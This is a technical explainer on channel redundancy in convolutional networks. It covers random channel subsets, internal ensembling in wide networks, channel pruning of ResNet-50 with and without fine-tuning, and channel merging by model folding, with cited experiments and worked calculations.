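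Measurements of intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the arrangement of images in the layer, support this explanation. Doimo and colleagues estimated it at 12 for the CIFAR-10 network and 14 for the CIFAR-100 network, although the layers have 512 and 1,024 channels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (Doimo, 2025) also connects low-dimensional representations to redundant groups. Nanda and colleagues found that a probe on $k$ random units did almost as well as a probe on the top $k$ principal components once $k$ exceeded about 20% of the layer. The top $k$ components capture the most variance that $k$ directions can, so a random group of that size misses little that the probe could have used.

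One theory of very wide networks also gives a reason to expect this. In that theory, a layer's channels behave like independent draws from a single distribution, so a random group is just a smaller sample, like a poll of 200 voters instead of 1,000. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained ResNet-18 at several widths on a version of CIFAR with five million images. The distribution of activations across channels in the final block was very similar at every width, as the theory predicts.

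But channels are not just arbitrary mixtures. Nanda and colleagues compared $k$ random units with $k$ random weighted sums of all the units, and the units did significantly better. If the units were already random mixtures, mixing them again should do little harm. Some of the gap might come from using the same settings to train the probes on every input. Even so, the result agrees with the finding by Bau's group that rotating a layer destroys most of its recognisable concepts.

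Random groups can also work when each channel is a specialised detector, if each class has enough relevant detectors. When a random 10% of a layer's channels are kept, a class with 50 relevant channels loses all of them only about 0.5% of the time ($0.9^{50}$), but a class with five loses all of them 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). This would explain why a few classes account for most of the loss and why distinguishing similar flowers takes more of the layer. Real layers probably combine both kinds of redundancy, and neither requires duplicate channels.

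### Do the groups act like an ensemble?

An ensemble is a set of separately trained networks whose predictions are averaged. Doimo and colleagues propose that a wide network does something similar internally, by averaging over its groups. In one sense this is true of any linear classifier. If $S_g$ is the part of a class score that comes from group $g$, and $b$ is the constant, the full score for $G$ groups is

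$$S=b+\sum_{g=1}^{G}S_g=b+G\,\overline{S}$$

where $\overline{S}$ is the average over groups. This holds even if one group can recognise only cats and another only dogs. The comparison with an ensemble is informative only if each group can classify well by itself and the groups make partly independent errors. On CIFAR, the groups above the critical size meet both conditions to a large extent.

The groups are still much less independent than separate networks because they share every earlier layer. If an early layer loses the detail that distinguishes a leopard from a jaguar, no group can recover it. This is presumably why an ensemble of 20 wide networks still outperforms one wide network.

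*Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022) measures how accuracy changes when members of an ensemble share parameters, using ensembles based on ResNet-50 and trained on CIFAR-100. Eight fully separate networks reached 80.26%. Accuracy fell to 80.04% when the members shared 6% of their parameters, 79.70% at 36% and 79.05% at 91%. The ensembles that share less also have more weights in total, so independence may not account for the whole difference.

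If wide networks already average internally, they should gain less from joining an ensemble. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, found this effect clearly in wide residual networks and faintly in VGG. But they suspected that their largest networks had too little regularisation, and the effect was stronger when they switched regularisation off. They also mention lower diversity among wide networks as a possible cause. The result is therefore consistent with internal averaging but isn't strong evidence for it.

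### One wide network or several narrow ones

In a related experiment on CIFAR-100, *Deep Ensembles on a Fixed Memory Budget* (Chirkova, Lobacheva and Vetrov, 2020) compares one wide network with several narrow ones that have the same total number of weights. A standard wide residual network with 36.8 million weights reached 80.60% accuracy. Sixteen networks a quarter as wide reached 82.52% when their predictions were averaged.

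A network a quarter as wide has about a sixteenth of the weights, so the sixteen narrow networks together have about as many weights as the wide one. But they have four times as many channels, with 160 each in the last layer, or 2,560 in total, compared with 640 in the wide network. In the wide network, a layer's filters can take input from every channel of the previous layer, while the ensemble has no connections between its members. The ensemble's higher accuracy suggests that many of those missing connections would improve accuracy less than additional channels trained from different starting points.

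Lobacheva and colleagues explain why averaging helps, using a loss that is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. If different networks give it a probability with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected loss of an ensemble of $n$ networks is approximately

$$L_n\approx-\log\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\mu^2 n}$$

Suppose half the networks give the correct class a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5. Then $\mu$ is 0.7 and $\sigma^2$ is 0.04. The expected loss is about 0.40 for one network and about 0.37 for the average of four. Averaging more networks cannot bring it below 0.36, because averaging removes the loss from disagreement between networks but not the loss from errors they share.

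In experiments by Chirkova and colleagues, averaging $n$ networks shrank the part of the loss that averaging can remove almost in proportion to $1/n$. For a single network, the excess loss above its own limit shrank roughly as one over the square root of the number of weights. Four copies of a network therefore cut the removable part to about a quarter, while one network with four times the weights cuts its excess only to about half. But the copies are limited by what networks of their size can learn, which is why a moderate number of medium-sized networks usually did best. At the smallest budgets, one network was better than any split.

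Other researchers have used the same idea to design networks. *Towards Better Accuracy-efficiency Trade-offs* (2020) argues that the benefit of width soon levels off, and divides a large network into several small ones that train together. *EnsembleNet* (2019) splits only the upper half of the network, replacing it with two branches that are each about 1.5 times narrower. Together, the branches have about 2/1.5², or 89%, of the original half's weights. This improved performance, but using more than two branches added little.

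Each of these narrow networks learned its own channels from scratch instead of taking them from a trained wide network, so the results don't show that a trained wide network contains sixteen independent parts. The results also depend on the training data. Chirkova and colleagues trained for 200 passes over at most 50,000 images, so networks with different starting weights could still differ widely in their predictions.

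Vyas and colleagues found the opposite when networks trained mostly on new images. Averaging narrow networks helped a little, but even large ensembles of them did worse than one wide network, and the gap was larger on harder tasks such as ImageNet. The narrow networks shared errors that averaging can't remove, which Vyas and colleagues call "the bias of narrower width". When they instead trained networks repeatedly on a small dataset with half its labels wrong, some ensembles of narrower networks beat ensembles of wider ones.

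This bias also appears with ordinary CIFAR-10 training. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (2023) averaged eight networks at each of several widths, and the wider networks still had lower bias. The wider networks also had more weights in total, so this doesn't contradict the result for equal numbers of weights. When the total number of weights is fixed, narrow networks can each be less accurate than a wider network but more accurate when averaged, if averaging removes enough of the variation between their predictions.

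*Wider Networks Learn Better Features* (2019) visualised inputs that activate a whole hidden layer instead of a single unit. The pictures suggested that wide networks hold more information than narrow ones with the same test accuracy, even after controlling for the number of weights. The paper suggests that this extra information could help on new tasks. If so, channels that look redundant on the original task may be useful on another.

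## Pruning channels from ResNet-50 with and without retraining

Keeping a random group of channels in a network's last layer leaves every earlier layer intact. Channel pruning removes channels throughout the network, so each layer receives damaged inputs as well as losing channels of its own. Engineers usually retrain the network afterwards, so its final accuracy depends partly on what the surviving channels learn during retraining. Pruning without retraining is a stricter test of whether the surviving channels already contained the information in the deleted ones.

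### The procedure and the scoring rules

Pruning usually starts from a trained network and a rule that scores its filters. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, work backwards through the network:

1. Score every filter in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the lowest-scoring 25%, 50% or 75%, along with the slices that read their channels in the next layer.
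3. Fine-tune the network for one epoch.
4. Move to the layer before and repeat until every chosen layer is narrower.
5. Fine-tune the finished network for 12 more epochs on a random tenth of the training images.

Other methods merge some of these steps. In *Loss-Aware Automatic Selection of Structured Pruning Criteria for Deep Neural Network Acceleration*, Ghimire, Lee and Kim (2025) prune a network after only a few epochs of training. At each step they try several scoring rules on every layer, make the cut that harms the network's performance least on a small sample of images, and resume training at intervals.

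The common scoring rules look for different signs that a channel is dispensable:

| Rule | Deletes channels with |
|---|---|
| L1 or L2 norm | small filter weights |
| Mean activation | low average activation |
| Average percentage of zeros | maps that are mostly zero |
| Entropy | nearly the same average output on every image |
| Sensitivity | weights that hardly affect the loss when they change slightly |
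| Geometric median | filters close to the others in the layer |
| KL divergence | little effect on the class probabilities when removed alone |

These rules can rank the same channels in opposite orders. The entropy rule sorts a channel's average output for each image into bins and calculates $E=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, where $p_j$ is the share of images in bin $j$. A channel that outputs 5 on every image has an entropy of 0, while one that outputs 0 on half the images and 2 on the rest has an entropy of about 0.69. The entropy rule therefore deletes the first channel, but the mean-activation rule deletes the second, because its average is only 1. The entropy rule's choice is better here because a constant channel carries no information about the image. Deleting that channel shifts the next layer's input by a fixed amount, which batch-normalisation recalibration can correct.

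### Why most studies leave the residual stream alone

The blocks in a stage share one residual stream, so deleting a channel from the stream means editing every convolution that writes to it or reads it. In the third stage of ResNet-50, which has six blocks, that means editing 14 convolutions, compared with two for a channel inside a block. Seven convolutions write to the stream channel (the last one in each block and the projection shortcut at the start of the stage), and seven read it (the first one in each of the five later blocks and two at the start of the next stage).

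The ties also make stream channels hard to score. The second block might write almost nothing to channel 17 while the fifth writes something essential, so a low score in one layer doesn't justify deleting the channel everywhere. Deleting different channels from each block doesn't work either, because the outputs would no longer line up for the addition. One remedy, which Ghimire and colleagues credit to Fang and colleagues, is to group all the tied weights, push them towards zero together during training and give the group a single score.

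Most of the ResNet-50 experiments below avoid the problem by pruning only inside the blocks. According to Mittal and colleagues, the standard practice is to prune either the first convolution of each block (16 layers in total) or the first two (32 layers).

The share of channels deleted is not the share of weights saved. An ordinary block with $C$ inner channels and $4C$ stream channels has $4C^2+9C^2+4C^2=17C^2$ convolutional weights. If a share $p$ of the inner channels remains in both layers, the first and last convolutions shrink by a factor of $p$ and the middle one by $p^2$, which leaves

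$$\frac{8p+9p^2}{17}$$

of the weights. Deleting 30% of the inner channels therefore leaves 59% of a block's weights, and deleting half leaves 37%.

### Choosing channels jointly, without retraining

Shu pruned channels from all 32 inner layers of a trained ResNet-50 and compared four rules for choosing which channels to keep. Each rule was followed by the same repair, without fine-tuning. The L2 rule keeps the filters with the largest weights. The strength-only rule keeps the channels whose activations vary most. The covariance rule also considers how the channels overlap, and the task-conditioned rule adds information from labelled images about how much each channel affects the loss.

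The covariance rule uses the determinant calculation from the earlier section on diversity measures, but with covariances instead of correlations, so a channel's strength counts as well as its overlap with others. It starts with the channel of highest variance, then keeps adding the one with the most variance that the chosen set $S$ cannot predict:

$$\delta_j=M_{jj}-M_{jS}\,M_{SS}^{-1}\,M_{Sj}$$

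Here $M$ is the covariance matrix. Suppose channels $a$, $b$ and $c$ have variances of 4, 3.5 and 1, $a$ and $b$ have a correlation of 0.9, and $c$ is independent of both. To keep two channels, the strength-only rule picks $a$ and $b$. The covariance rule also starts with $a$, but $a$ predicts 81% of $b$'s variance, leaving 0.67 unexplained. None of $c$'s variance of 1 is explained by $a$, so the rule picks $c$ second.

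The table shows accuracy on ImageNet after repair, averaged over three runs with different calibration images.

| Rule | 30% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 47.7% | 31.3% |
| Strength only | 59.8% | 43.1% |
| Covariance | 65.4% | 53.9% |
| Task-conditioned | 67.7% | 56.3% |

The covariance rule beat the strength-only rule in all three runs at both rates, by an average of 5.6 points at 30% and 10.8 at 40%. The correlations seem to be responsible, because the advantage shrank to between 1.4 and 1.7 points when Shu halved them in the calculation. Each accuracy has a sampling error of about one point because the test used 2,048 images, but the differences between the rules are more reliable because the rules were tested on the same images.

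Shu doesn't report the intact network's accuracy on these images. Intact copies of ResNet-50 in the other ImageNet studies below score between 74.5% and 76.7%, and newer training recipes reach about 80%. The covariance rule therefore probably lowers accuracy by 9 to 15 percentage points at 30% deletion and by 20 to 26 at 40%. Even at 30%, the repaired network's top answer matches the original's on only 71.5% of images. Weighted sums of the remaining channels can recover much of what the deleted channels did, but a good deal is still lost.

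### What regression and recalibration each restore

The repair has two steps. The first is a regression that predicts each deleted channel from the kept ones. If $A_S$ holds the activations of the kept channels and $A_R$ those of the deleted ones, the prediction is $A_R\approx A_S B$, with

$$B=\big(\mathbb{E}[A_S^\top A_S]+\rho I\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[A_S^\top A_R]$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant that stops the coefficients from becoming too large. The next layer's weights on the kept channels then change from $W_S$ to $W_S+W_R B^\top$, so the prediction costs nothing when the network runs. If the next layer gives $a$ a weight of 2 and $b$ a weight of 5, and the regression finds $b\approx0.9a$, the new weight on $a$ is 2 + 5 × 0.9 = 6.5.

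The second step re-estimates the batch-normalisation means and variances, which is necessary because regression restores only the predictable part of each channel. If $a$ and $b$ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the original sum $2a+5b$ has a variance of 47, while its replacement $6.5a$ has a variance of 42.25. The stored variance is then too large, so batch normalisation shrinks the signal by about 5%. Such errors can build up across 32 layers.

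Shu measured accuracy after each step in one representative run, so the final column differs slightly from the averages above.

| Rule | Deleted | No repair | Regression | Regression and recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm | 30% | 0.6% | 39.6% | 49.6% |
| Strength only | 30% | 0.0% | 52.1% | 59.6% |
| Covariance | 30% | 0.6% | 55.0% | 64.1% |
| Task-conditioned | 30% | 11.1% | 65.3% | 68.7% |
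| L2 norm | 40% | 0.2% | 16.2% | 31.6% |
| Strength only | 40% | 0.2% | 25.3% | 44.3% |
| Covariance | 40% | 0.2% | 27.9% | 50.2% |
| Task-conditioned | 40% | 0.9% | 48.2% | 56.2% |

Without repair, the network is useless under almost every rule. So by the strictest definition of removable, none of these sets of channels are removable, including those that score best after repair. Recalibration matters more at the higher deletion rate. For the covariance rule, it adds 9 points at 30% deletion and 22 at 40%. The regression always came before recalibration, so we can't tell how much recalibration could do by itself.

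### Random choices and higher rates without retraining

A separate experiment by Shu compared more rules on six architectures. Accuracy was much lower than in the earlier table, and the covariance rule reached only 40.9% on ResNet-50 at 30% deletion and 18.8% at 40%. These figures can be compared with one another, but not with those in the earlier table.

Deleting the filters with the smallest weights was worse than deleting filters at random. At 30% deletion, random selection reached 21.7%, compared with 11.9% for the L2 rule and 5.6% for the L1 rule, though it was still well below the covariance rule. One possible reason is that batch normalisation cancels the size of a filter's weights. Doubling them all doubles the channel's mean and standard deviation, so the normalised output stays the same. But ranking channels by their learned scale $\gamma$, which applies after that cancellation,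 did no better, at 6.0%. Perhaps any rule based only on individual size tends to leave channels that overlap, whereas a random set samples all kinds.

The ranking of rules also varies with the architecture. At 40% deletion, the covariance rule beat the L2 rule by 15 points on ResNet-50 and by 33 on ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network. On MobileNetV2, a small network for phones, the covariance rule did nearly 3 points worse than the L2 rule.

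Deleting half of the inner channels reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 5.4% with the covariance rule and 9.9% with the task-conditioned rule. In this experiment, the remaining channels could not compensate for the deleted ones, even with regression and recalibration.

Better repair can help at extreme pruning rates, at least on an easier task. In *Adaptive Signal Resuscitation*, Zhan, Chen and Hu (2026) removed 90% of the individual weights in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 and did not train the remaining weights further. Recalibration alone gave 28.0% accuracy. Rescaling each layer to its old variance before recalibrating gave 41.0%, and rescaling each channel separately gave 55.6%.

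The channel-by-channel method has to avoid amplifying noise. If pruning reduces a channel's variance from 4 to 1, multiplying its output by 2 restores it. If the variance falls from 4 to 0.0001, the factor would be 200, and what remains of the signal is probably noise. Zhan and colleagues therefore pull the factor $\hat\gamma_i$ towards 1 when the remaining variance $v_i$ is small compared with the layer's median $\lambda$:

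$$\gamma_i=s_i\hat\gamma_i+(1-s_i),\qquad s_i=\frac{v_i}{v_i+\lambda}$$

When the median is 1, the first channel's factor is 1.5 and the second's is about 1.02. The experiment shows that accuracy right after pruning understates how much useful signal the surviving weights carry. It does not show that ResNet-50 could lose 90% of its channels, because it removed scattered weights and left every channel in place.

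### Random and selective pruning with retraining

Fine-tuning largely removes the advantage of choosing channels carefully. Mittal and colleagues compared deleting channels at random with choosing them by ranking rules on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which scored 74.5% and about 69% on ImageNet before pruning. The table shows accuracy after the five-step procedure, where "smallest weights" means the L1 rule.

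| Network | Filters deleted | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 16 layers | random | 72.2% | 68.3% | 61.7% |
| ResNet-50, 16 layers | smallest weights | 71.4% | 67.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet-50, 32 layers | random | 69.6% | 63.7% | 51.8% |
| ResNet-50, 32 layers | smallest weights | 69.1% | 63.3% | 51.4% |
| VGG-16 | random | 65.0% | 56.9% | 41.5% |
| VGG-16 | smallest weights | 66.7% | 59.3% | 43.6% |
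| VGG-16 | least sensitive | 63.6% | 54.3% | 37.9% |

On ResNet-50, random deletion did better than the L1 rule in all six comparisons, but by less than one point each time. With only one figure per setting, these differences could easily be due to chance. On VGG-16, the L1 rule was about two points better than random, but the other five rules that Mittal and colleagues tried did about as well as random deletion or worse.

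These networks recovered only part of their accuracy, but the final fine-tuning used a tenth of the training images. VGG-16 with half its filters deleted at random reached 56.9% accuracy with that tenth and 67.0% with all the images, while the L1 rule's lead over random deletion shrank from 2.4 points to 0.6. Careful selection may therefore give a small advantage that fades as training continues.

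Mittal and colleagues also measured VGG-16's accuracy immediately after pruning each layer, before fine-tuning. Random deletion did no more harm than the ranking rules, except in the first four layers, where the L1 rule did less harm. They suggest that those layers have too few filters to cut carelessly. Their test is less severe than Shu's because the network has already adapted to the earlier cuts when they prune each layer. Shu's 0% to 11% is the best indication of the initial damage to ResNet-50 when every inner layer is cut at once.

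Fine-tuning affected accuracy far more than which channels were deleted. After half the channels in 32 layers were deleted at random, fine-tuning raised ResNet-50's accuracy to 63.7%, higher than any of Shu's rules achieved at 40% deletion without fine-tuning.

The same pattern held when the network had to recognize only some classes. Mittal and colleagues pruned VGG-16 for 52 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and fine-tuned it on those classes alone. With half its filters deleted, the network reached 79.5% accuracy when they used gradients to keep the filters most important to the 52 classes, and 82.0% when they deleted filters at random. Earlier experiments showed that small groups of channels are crucial to particular classes in a network that isn't retrained, but other channels can apparently take over once training resumes.

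### How many channels each layer loses

Li and colleagues use a version of "random pruning" in which only the number of channels each layer loses is random. They draw 100 combinations of layer widths and repair each pruned network by least squares. They fine-tune the best five for five epochs and the best of those for 25 more.

Pruning cut ResNet-50's computation by about 30%, roughly what deleting a quarter of its inner channels would save. Six rules for scoring channels gave accuracies from 75.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.15% for the intact network. Extending the fine-tuning from 25 to 100 epochs added 0.75 points, more than the gap between the best and worst rules. The results support Mittal's finding that the scoring rule hardly matters after long fine-tuning.

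Several other results suggest that the number of channels left in each layer matters more than which ones they are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Channel Pruning through Structural Redundancy Reduction*, widened one layer of AlexNet or VGG-16 to four times its normal width. Deleting random filters from that layer worked better than deleting the lowest-ranked filters from the whole network, until 81% to 95% of the widened layer was gone, as expected if most of the extra width was spare. In networks of normal width, deleting random filters from the widest layers worked better than ranking on AlexNet but not on VGG-16.

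Spare channels can be concentrated in the same layers from run to run. In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed 60% of the channels from VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using a method that pushes unneeded batch-normalisation scales towards zero during training. Layers 2 to 6 kept nearly all their channels, while layer 11 kept about 48 of its 512, a number that varied by only about three over five runs. In residual networks, the same kind of pruning cut all the stages about equally, so the extreme redundancy of VGG's late layers may be specific to VGG.

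### Training the pruned shape from scratch

If the surviving weights are valuable, a pruned network should beat one of the same shape trained from random weights. Liu and colleagues tested this for several published pruning methods. The table shows how much accuracy ResNet-50 lost on ImageNet when pruned with ThiNet, a method that removes the channels that least affect the next layer's activations.

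| Channels kept | Pruned and fine-tuned | From scratch, same epochs | From scratch, longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3.1 points | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 4.1 points | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 6.7 points | 5.2 | 4.6 |

"Same epochs" means training for as many epochs as the original network. The longer training used about as much computation as training the original, with at most twice as many epochs. Liu and colleagues conclude that inherited weights are usually no better than random ones, and that the useful result of pruning is the set of layer widths it finds.

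The ResNet-50 comparison is not quite even, because the fine-tuned results come from the original ThiNet paper, which used different software and a slightly less accurate starting network. But Liu and colleagues ran both fine-tuning and training from scratch themselves for the L1 rule on ResNet-34, and training from scratch for longer still did better, by 0.5 and 0.6 points.

Those margins are small enough for the fine-tuning settings to matter. In *Dynamical Isometry*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021) object that Liu and colleagues used much too low a learning rate for fine-tuning. They cite earlier work in which a higher rate improved a pruned ResNet-34 by more than one point, which would be enough to reverse the result. They report that even simple L1 pruning beats training from scratch when the learning rates are suitable.

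Wang and colleagues found that pruning weakens the signals that pass through a network. If each of ten layers shrinks small changes in its input to 80% of their size, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of a change reaches the output, and training becomes slow. They also found that fine-tuning gradually restores the signals, and does so faster at a higher learning rate. A short run at a low rate therefore stops before the network has recovered.

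They demonstrated this on a seven-layer network for handwritten digits, with no ReLUs and 90% of its units pruned. Fine-tuning for 90 epochs at the low learning rate gave 87.6% accuracy. When they first made the remaining weight vectors in each layer perpendicular and of equal length, the same fine-tuning gave 92.7%, as good as training from scratch or not pruning at all. This result supports their account of slow fine-tuning, but a network without ReLUs can compute only weighted sums of its inputs, so its tolerance of pruning is little evidence of how well ResNet-50 tolerates it.

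Other comparisons also favour fine-tuning. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2018), a longer version of the Mittal study, reports that a half-width VGG-16 trained from scratch got 61.9%, about five points below networks pruned to the same shape. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (2023) describes conflicting published results, but fine-tuning generally did better in its own tests, most clearly on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues suspect that studies of this kind train the small network for too short a time or with poor settings. Overall, the evidence seems to favour inherited weights when training is limited, but their advantage seems to shrink or disappear when the small network trains for long enough.

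### Relearning is not the same as having a copy

Under either view, recovery after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the deleted channels were redundant. For example, a layer might have one channel that detects stripes, one that detects spots and one that does nothing useful. If someone deletes the stripe detector, fine-tuning can train the idle channel to detect stripes. Accuracy then returns in full, although no other channel detected stripes when the original was deleted.

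Liu's results suggest that a network of the same shape can do as well when trained from random weights, so high accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show that the surviving channels held anything useful, let alone copies of the deleted ones.

Restricting which weights may change gives a better test. Mittal and colleagues pruned half the filters in VGG-16 and retrained only some of its layers:

| Layers retrained | Accuracy |
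|---|---|
| Fully connected layers only | 8% |
| The pruned layer and its neighbours | 57.9% |
| Convolutional layers only | 66.2% |
| All layers | 67% |

The fully connected layers at the end contain most of VGG-16's weights, yet they could not make up for the lost filters alone. Nearly all the recovery came from changes in the convolutional layers, as we would expect if the network were relearning what it had lost. The 8% doesn't prove that the information was gone, because the damage passed through many uncorrected layers before reaching the end. Even if the removed channels were copies of remaining ones, the next layer would need some adjustment, such as the one Shu's regression makes.

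Retraining also noticeably changed the surviving filters. In one layer, the L1 rule kept the half of the filters with the largest weights, which left the distribution of their sizes lopsided. Retraining moved it back towards a bell curve, and Mittal and colleagues take this as a sign that weight size is a poor guide to which filters a network needs.

Shu's experiment comes closer to measuring redundancy, because the filters that produce the remaining channels keep their weights and the next layer can only combine those channels differently. By this measure, a well-chosen 70% of ResNet-50's inner channels can replace much of the other 30%, but the replacement is much worse when 40% are removed. Networks that are fine-tuned after pruning tolerate far deeper cuts, probably mostly because they relearn during fine-tuning.

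### Which classes and images suffer

*What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* found that pruning damages some classes more than others, and that this uneven damage grows with the amount of pruning. The study trained 30 copies of ResNet-50 at each of several pruning levels, removing individual weights gradually during training so the networks could adapt. A class counts as affected if its accuracy changed significantly relative to the network's overall accuracy. An image counts as changed if the most common prediction among the 30 pruned copies differs from the most common prediction among the unpruned copies.

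| Weights removed | Accuracy | Classes affected, of 1,000 | Images changed, of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | – | – |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The figures for 30% pruning are close to what chance would produce. The study used a 5% significance threshold, so about 50 of 1,000 classes would pass it even if pruning affected every class equally. Storing the weights with 16-bit precision, which barely changed accuracy, affected 58 classes and changed the predictions for 2,019 images. Chance can't explain the results at 90% pruning. Accuracy fell by only four points, but well over half the classes shifted relative to the average, and the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

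The images whose predictions changed after pruning were already hard for unpruned networks, which classified only about 40% of them correctly. In a study with 85 participants, people judged that 44% of these images required telling apart very similar classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9% of other images. About 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others, so some of the changed predictions may not be real mistakes.

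These results come from removing individual weights, and removing whole channels could have different effects. They are consistent with the results from random groups of channels, where distinguishing similar flowers required much more of the layer than classifying simple photographs. The weights or channels that a network can lose with little effect on its average score may be the ones that help it distinguish its most similar classes.

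## Averaging similar channels together

Pruning keeps some channels unchanged and discards the rest, while merging replaces a group of similar channels with their average, which preserves part of each channel's information. If a trained layer contains many near copies, merging them should reduce accuracy only slightly, even without retraining. Merging therefore tests for copies more directly than pruning does.

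### Splitting a channel and putting it back together

Merging reverses an older method for making networks wider. *Net2Net* (Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens, 2015) enlarges a trained network without changing its output, so that training can continue instead of starting again. It copies randomly chosen channels and divides each one's outgoing weights by its number of copies. If the next layer gives channel $a$ a weight of 6, three copies with weights of 2 contribute $2a+2a+2a=6a$, the same as before. Each copy also needs the original's batch-normalisation scale, or it will compute something different.

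Chen and colleagues tried this on an Inception network for ImageNet. They first trained a version with about 55% of the usual channels in its main modules, then widened it to full size and trained it further. The widened network became as accurate as a full-sized one trained from scratch, but sooner. About 45% of the channels in those modules had started as copies, so channels that are completely redundant at one point in training can become useful later. They recommend adding a little noise to the copies so that the channels can diverge.

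Two exact copies of $a$ with outgoing weights $u$ and $v$ contribute $ua+va=(u+v)a$, so one channel with the summed weight can replace both, whatever the weights are. In the network that Casper's group constructed, the two copies had weights of 51 and −49, and deleting either one ruined the output. Merging them into one channel with a weight of 2 leaves the output unchanged.

If the channels differ, merging introduces an error. Suppose their activations are $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the merged channel carries the average:

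$$u a_1+v a_2-(u+v)\,\frac{a_1+a_2}{2}=\frac{(u-v)(a_1-a_2)}{2}$$

The error is small if the two activations are similar or if the next layer gives them similar weights. But the next layer has many output channels, each with its own weights, and two different channels are unlikely to have equal weights in all of them.

Most merging methods also average the filters, which are applied before the ReLU, instead of the activations after it. If two channels equal 3 and −1 before the ReLU, they equal 3 and 0 after it, with an average of 1.5, but the averaged filter gives 1. Apart from coincidences, simple averaging is therefore exact only for copies. *Neuron Merging* also handles scaled copies. If one channel is always twice another, the method drops the larger one and adds twice its outgoing weight to the other's, which is exact because $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$.

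### How model folding works

Wang, Šikić and colleagues (2025), in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress*, developed a method called model folding, which needs neither training images nor fine-tuning. It works through the network layer by layer:

1. List the numbers that describe each channel: its filter weights, its batch-normalisation values and the weights that the next layer applies to it.
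2. Sort these lists into $k$ groups with k-means clustering.
3. Replace each group with one channel whose filter is the group's average.
4. Add up the group's outgoing weights in the next layer.
5. Correct the size of the new channel's activations.

K-means starts with $k$ guesses at the centres of the groups. It assigns each list to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps. The aim is to minimise the total squared distance between the lists and their centres, but the usual algorithm can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

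For example, suppose three channels have filters (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) and (0, 1), with outgoing weights of 2, 3 and −1. With $k=2$, the first two channels form a group and are replaced by one channel, whose filter is their average, (0.9, 0.1), and whose outgoing weight is their sum, 5. The third channel does not change.

The error in the formula above depends on the difference between the activations multiplied by the difference between the outgoing weights, so it makes sense to include the outgoing weights when forming groups and to keep both differences small.

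Every convolution that writes to the residual stream has to merge the same channels, so Wang and colleagues cluster the filters of these convolutions jointly to get one shared grouping. If two channels have similar filters in one block and different ones in the next, no single grouping suits both blocks. But sharing a grouping allows folding to narrow the stream itself, which most studies of pruning in ResNet-50 avoid.

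### Why averaged channels shrink

Averaging reduces the size of a signal unless the channels are perfectly correlated. Suppose $N$ channels each have a variance of 1 and an average correlation of $r$. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are $N$ variances of 1 and $N(N-1)$ covariances that average $r$, and dividing the sum by $N$ divides its variance by $N^2$. The average therefore has a variance of

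$$V=\frac{N+N(N-1)r}{N^2}=\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}$$

Multiplying the averaged channel by $1/\sqrt{V}$ restores its variance to 1.

| Channels averaged | Average correlation | Variance of the average | Scaling needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 1.58 |
| 256 | 0.05 | 0.054 | 4.3 |
| 256 | 0 | 0.004 | 16 |

The average of two nearly identical channels needs almost no rescaling, but averaging many dissimilar channels removes almost all of the signal. Later layers then receive much weaker signals than they did in training. *REPAIR* (2022) introduced the term "variance collapse" for this effect in networks made by averaging the weights of two separately trained ones. Rescaling the activations largely solved the problem in those networks. For two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, it cut the loss from merging to 1.5%, compared with 16% for an earlier method.

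The right scaling factor depends on $r$, which can be measured from the layer's activations on real images. Wang and colleagues also devised two substitutes for use when no images are available. The one that takes less computation assumes that the layer's inputs are uncorrelated, in which case the correlation between two channels equals the cosine similarity of their filters. The result can be badly wrong. For the earlier pair of channels, with an activation correlation of 0.9 but a filter cosine of 0, this method would multiply the average by 1.41 instead of 1.03.

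The other substitute creates artificial images. Like feature visualisation, it starts from noise and adjusts the pixels, but mainly to match the means and variances stored in the network's batch normalisation. One batch of these images is enough to recalibrate the folded network. On ResNet-18, this worked about as well as using real images. The first substitute, which needs less computation, did somewhat worse, but still much better than averaging the stored statistics without correction.

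Rescaling the average doesn't restore the differences between the channels. If four channels all have correlations of 0.2 with one another, their average explains only 40% of each one's variance, and multiplying it by 1.58 doesn't change that. If the channels were 5, 1, 0 and 2 on some image, the next layer receives one number instead of four, and it's impossible to recover from that number which channels were active.

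Rescaling the average raises its mean squared error against each of the four channels from 0.60 to about 0.74. Rescaling still helps the network because the later normalisation steps and ReLU thresholds depend on signals being roughly the size they were in training.

### Accuracy after folding

A folded ResNet-18 with 70% of its weights removed kept more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. Networks pruned by weight size to the same level barely beat the 10% expected from guessing. The folded network probably still had more than half its channels, because keeping 55% of the channels in every layer removes about 70% of the weights.

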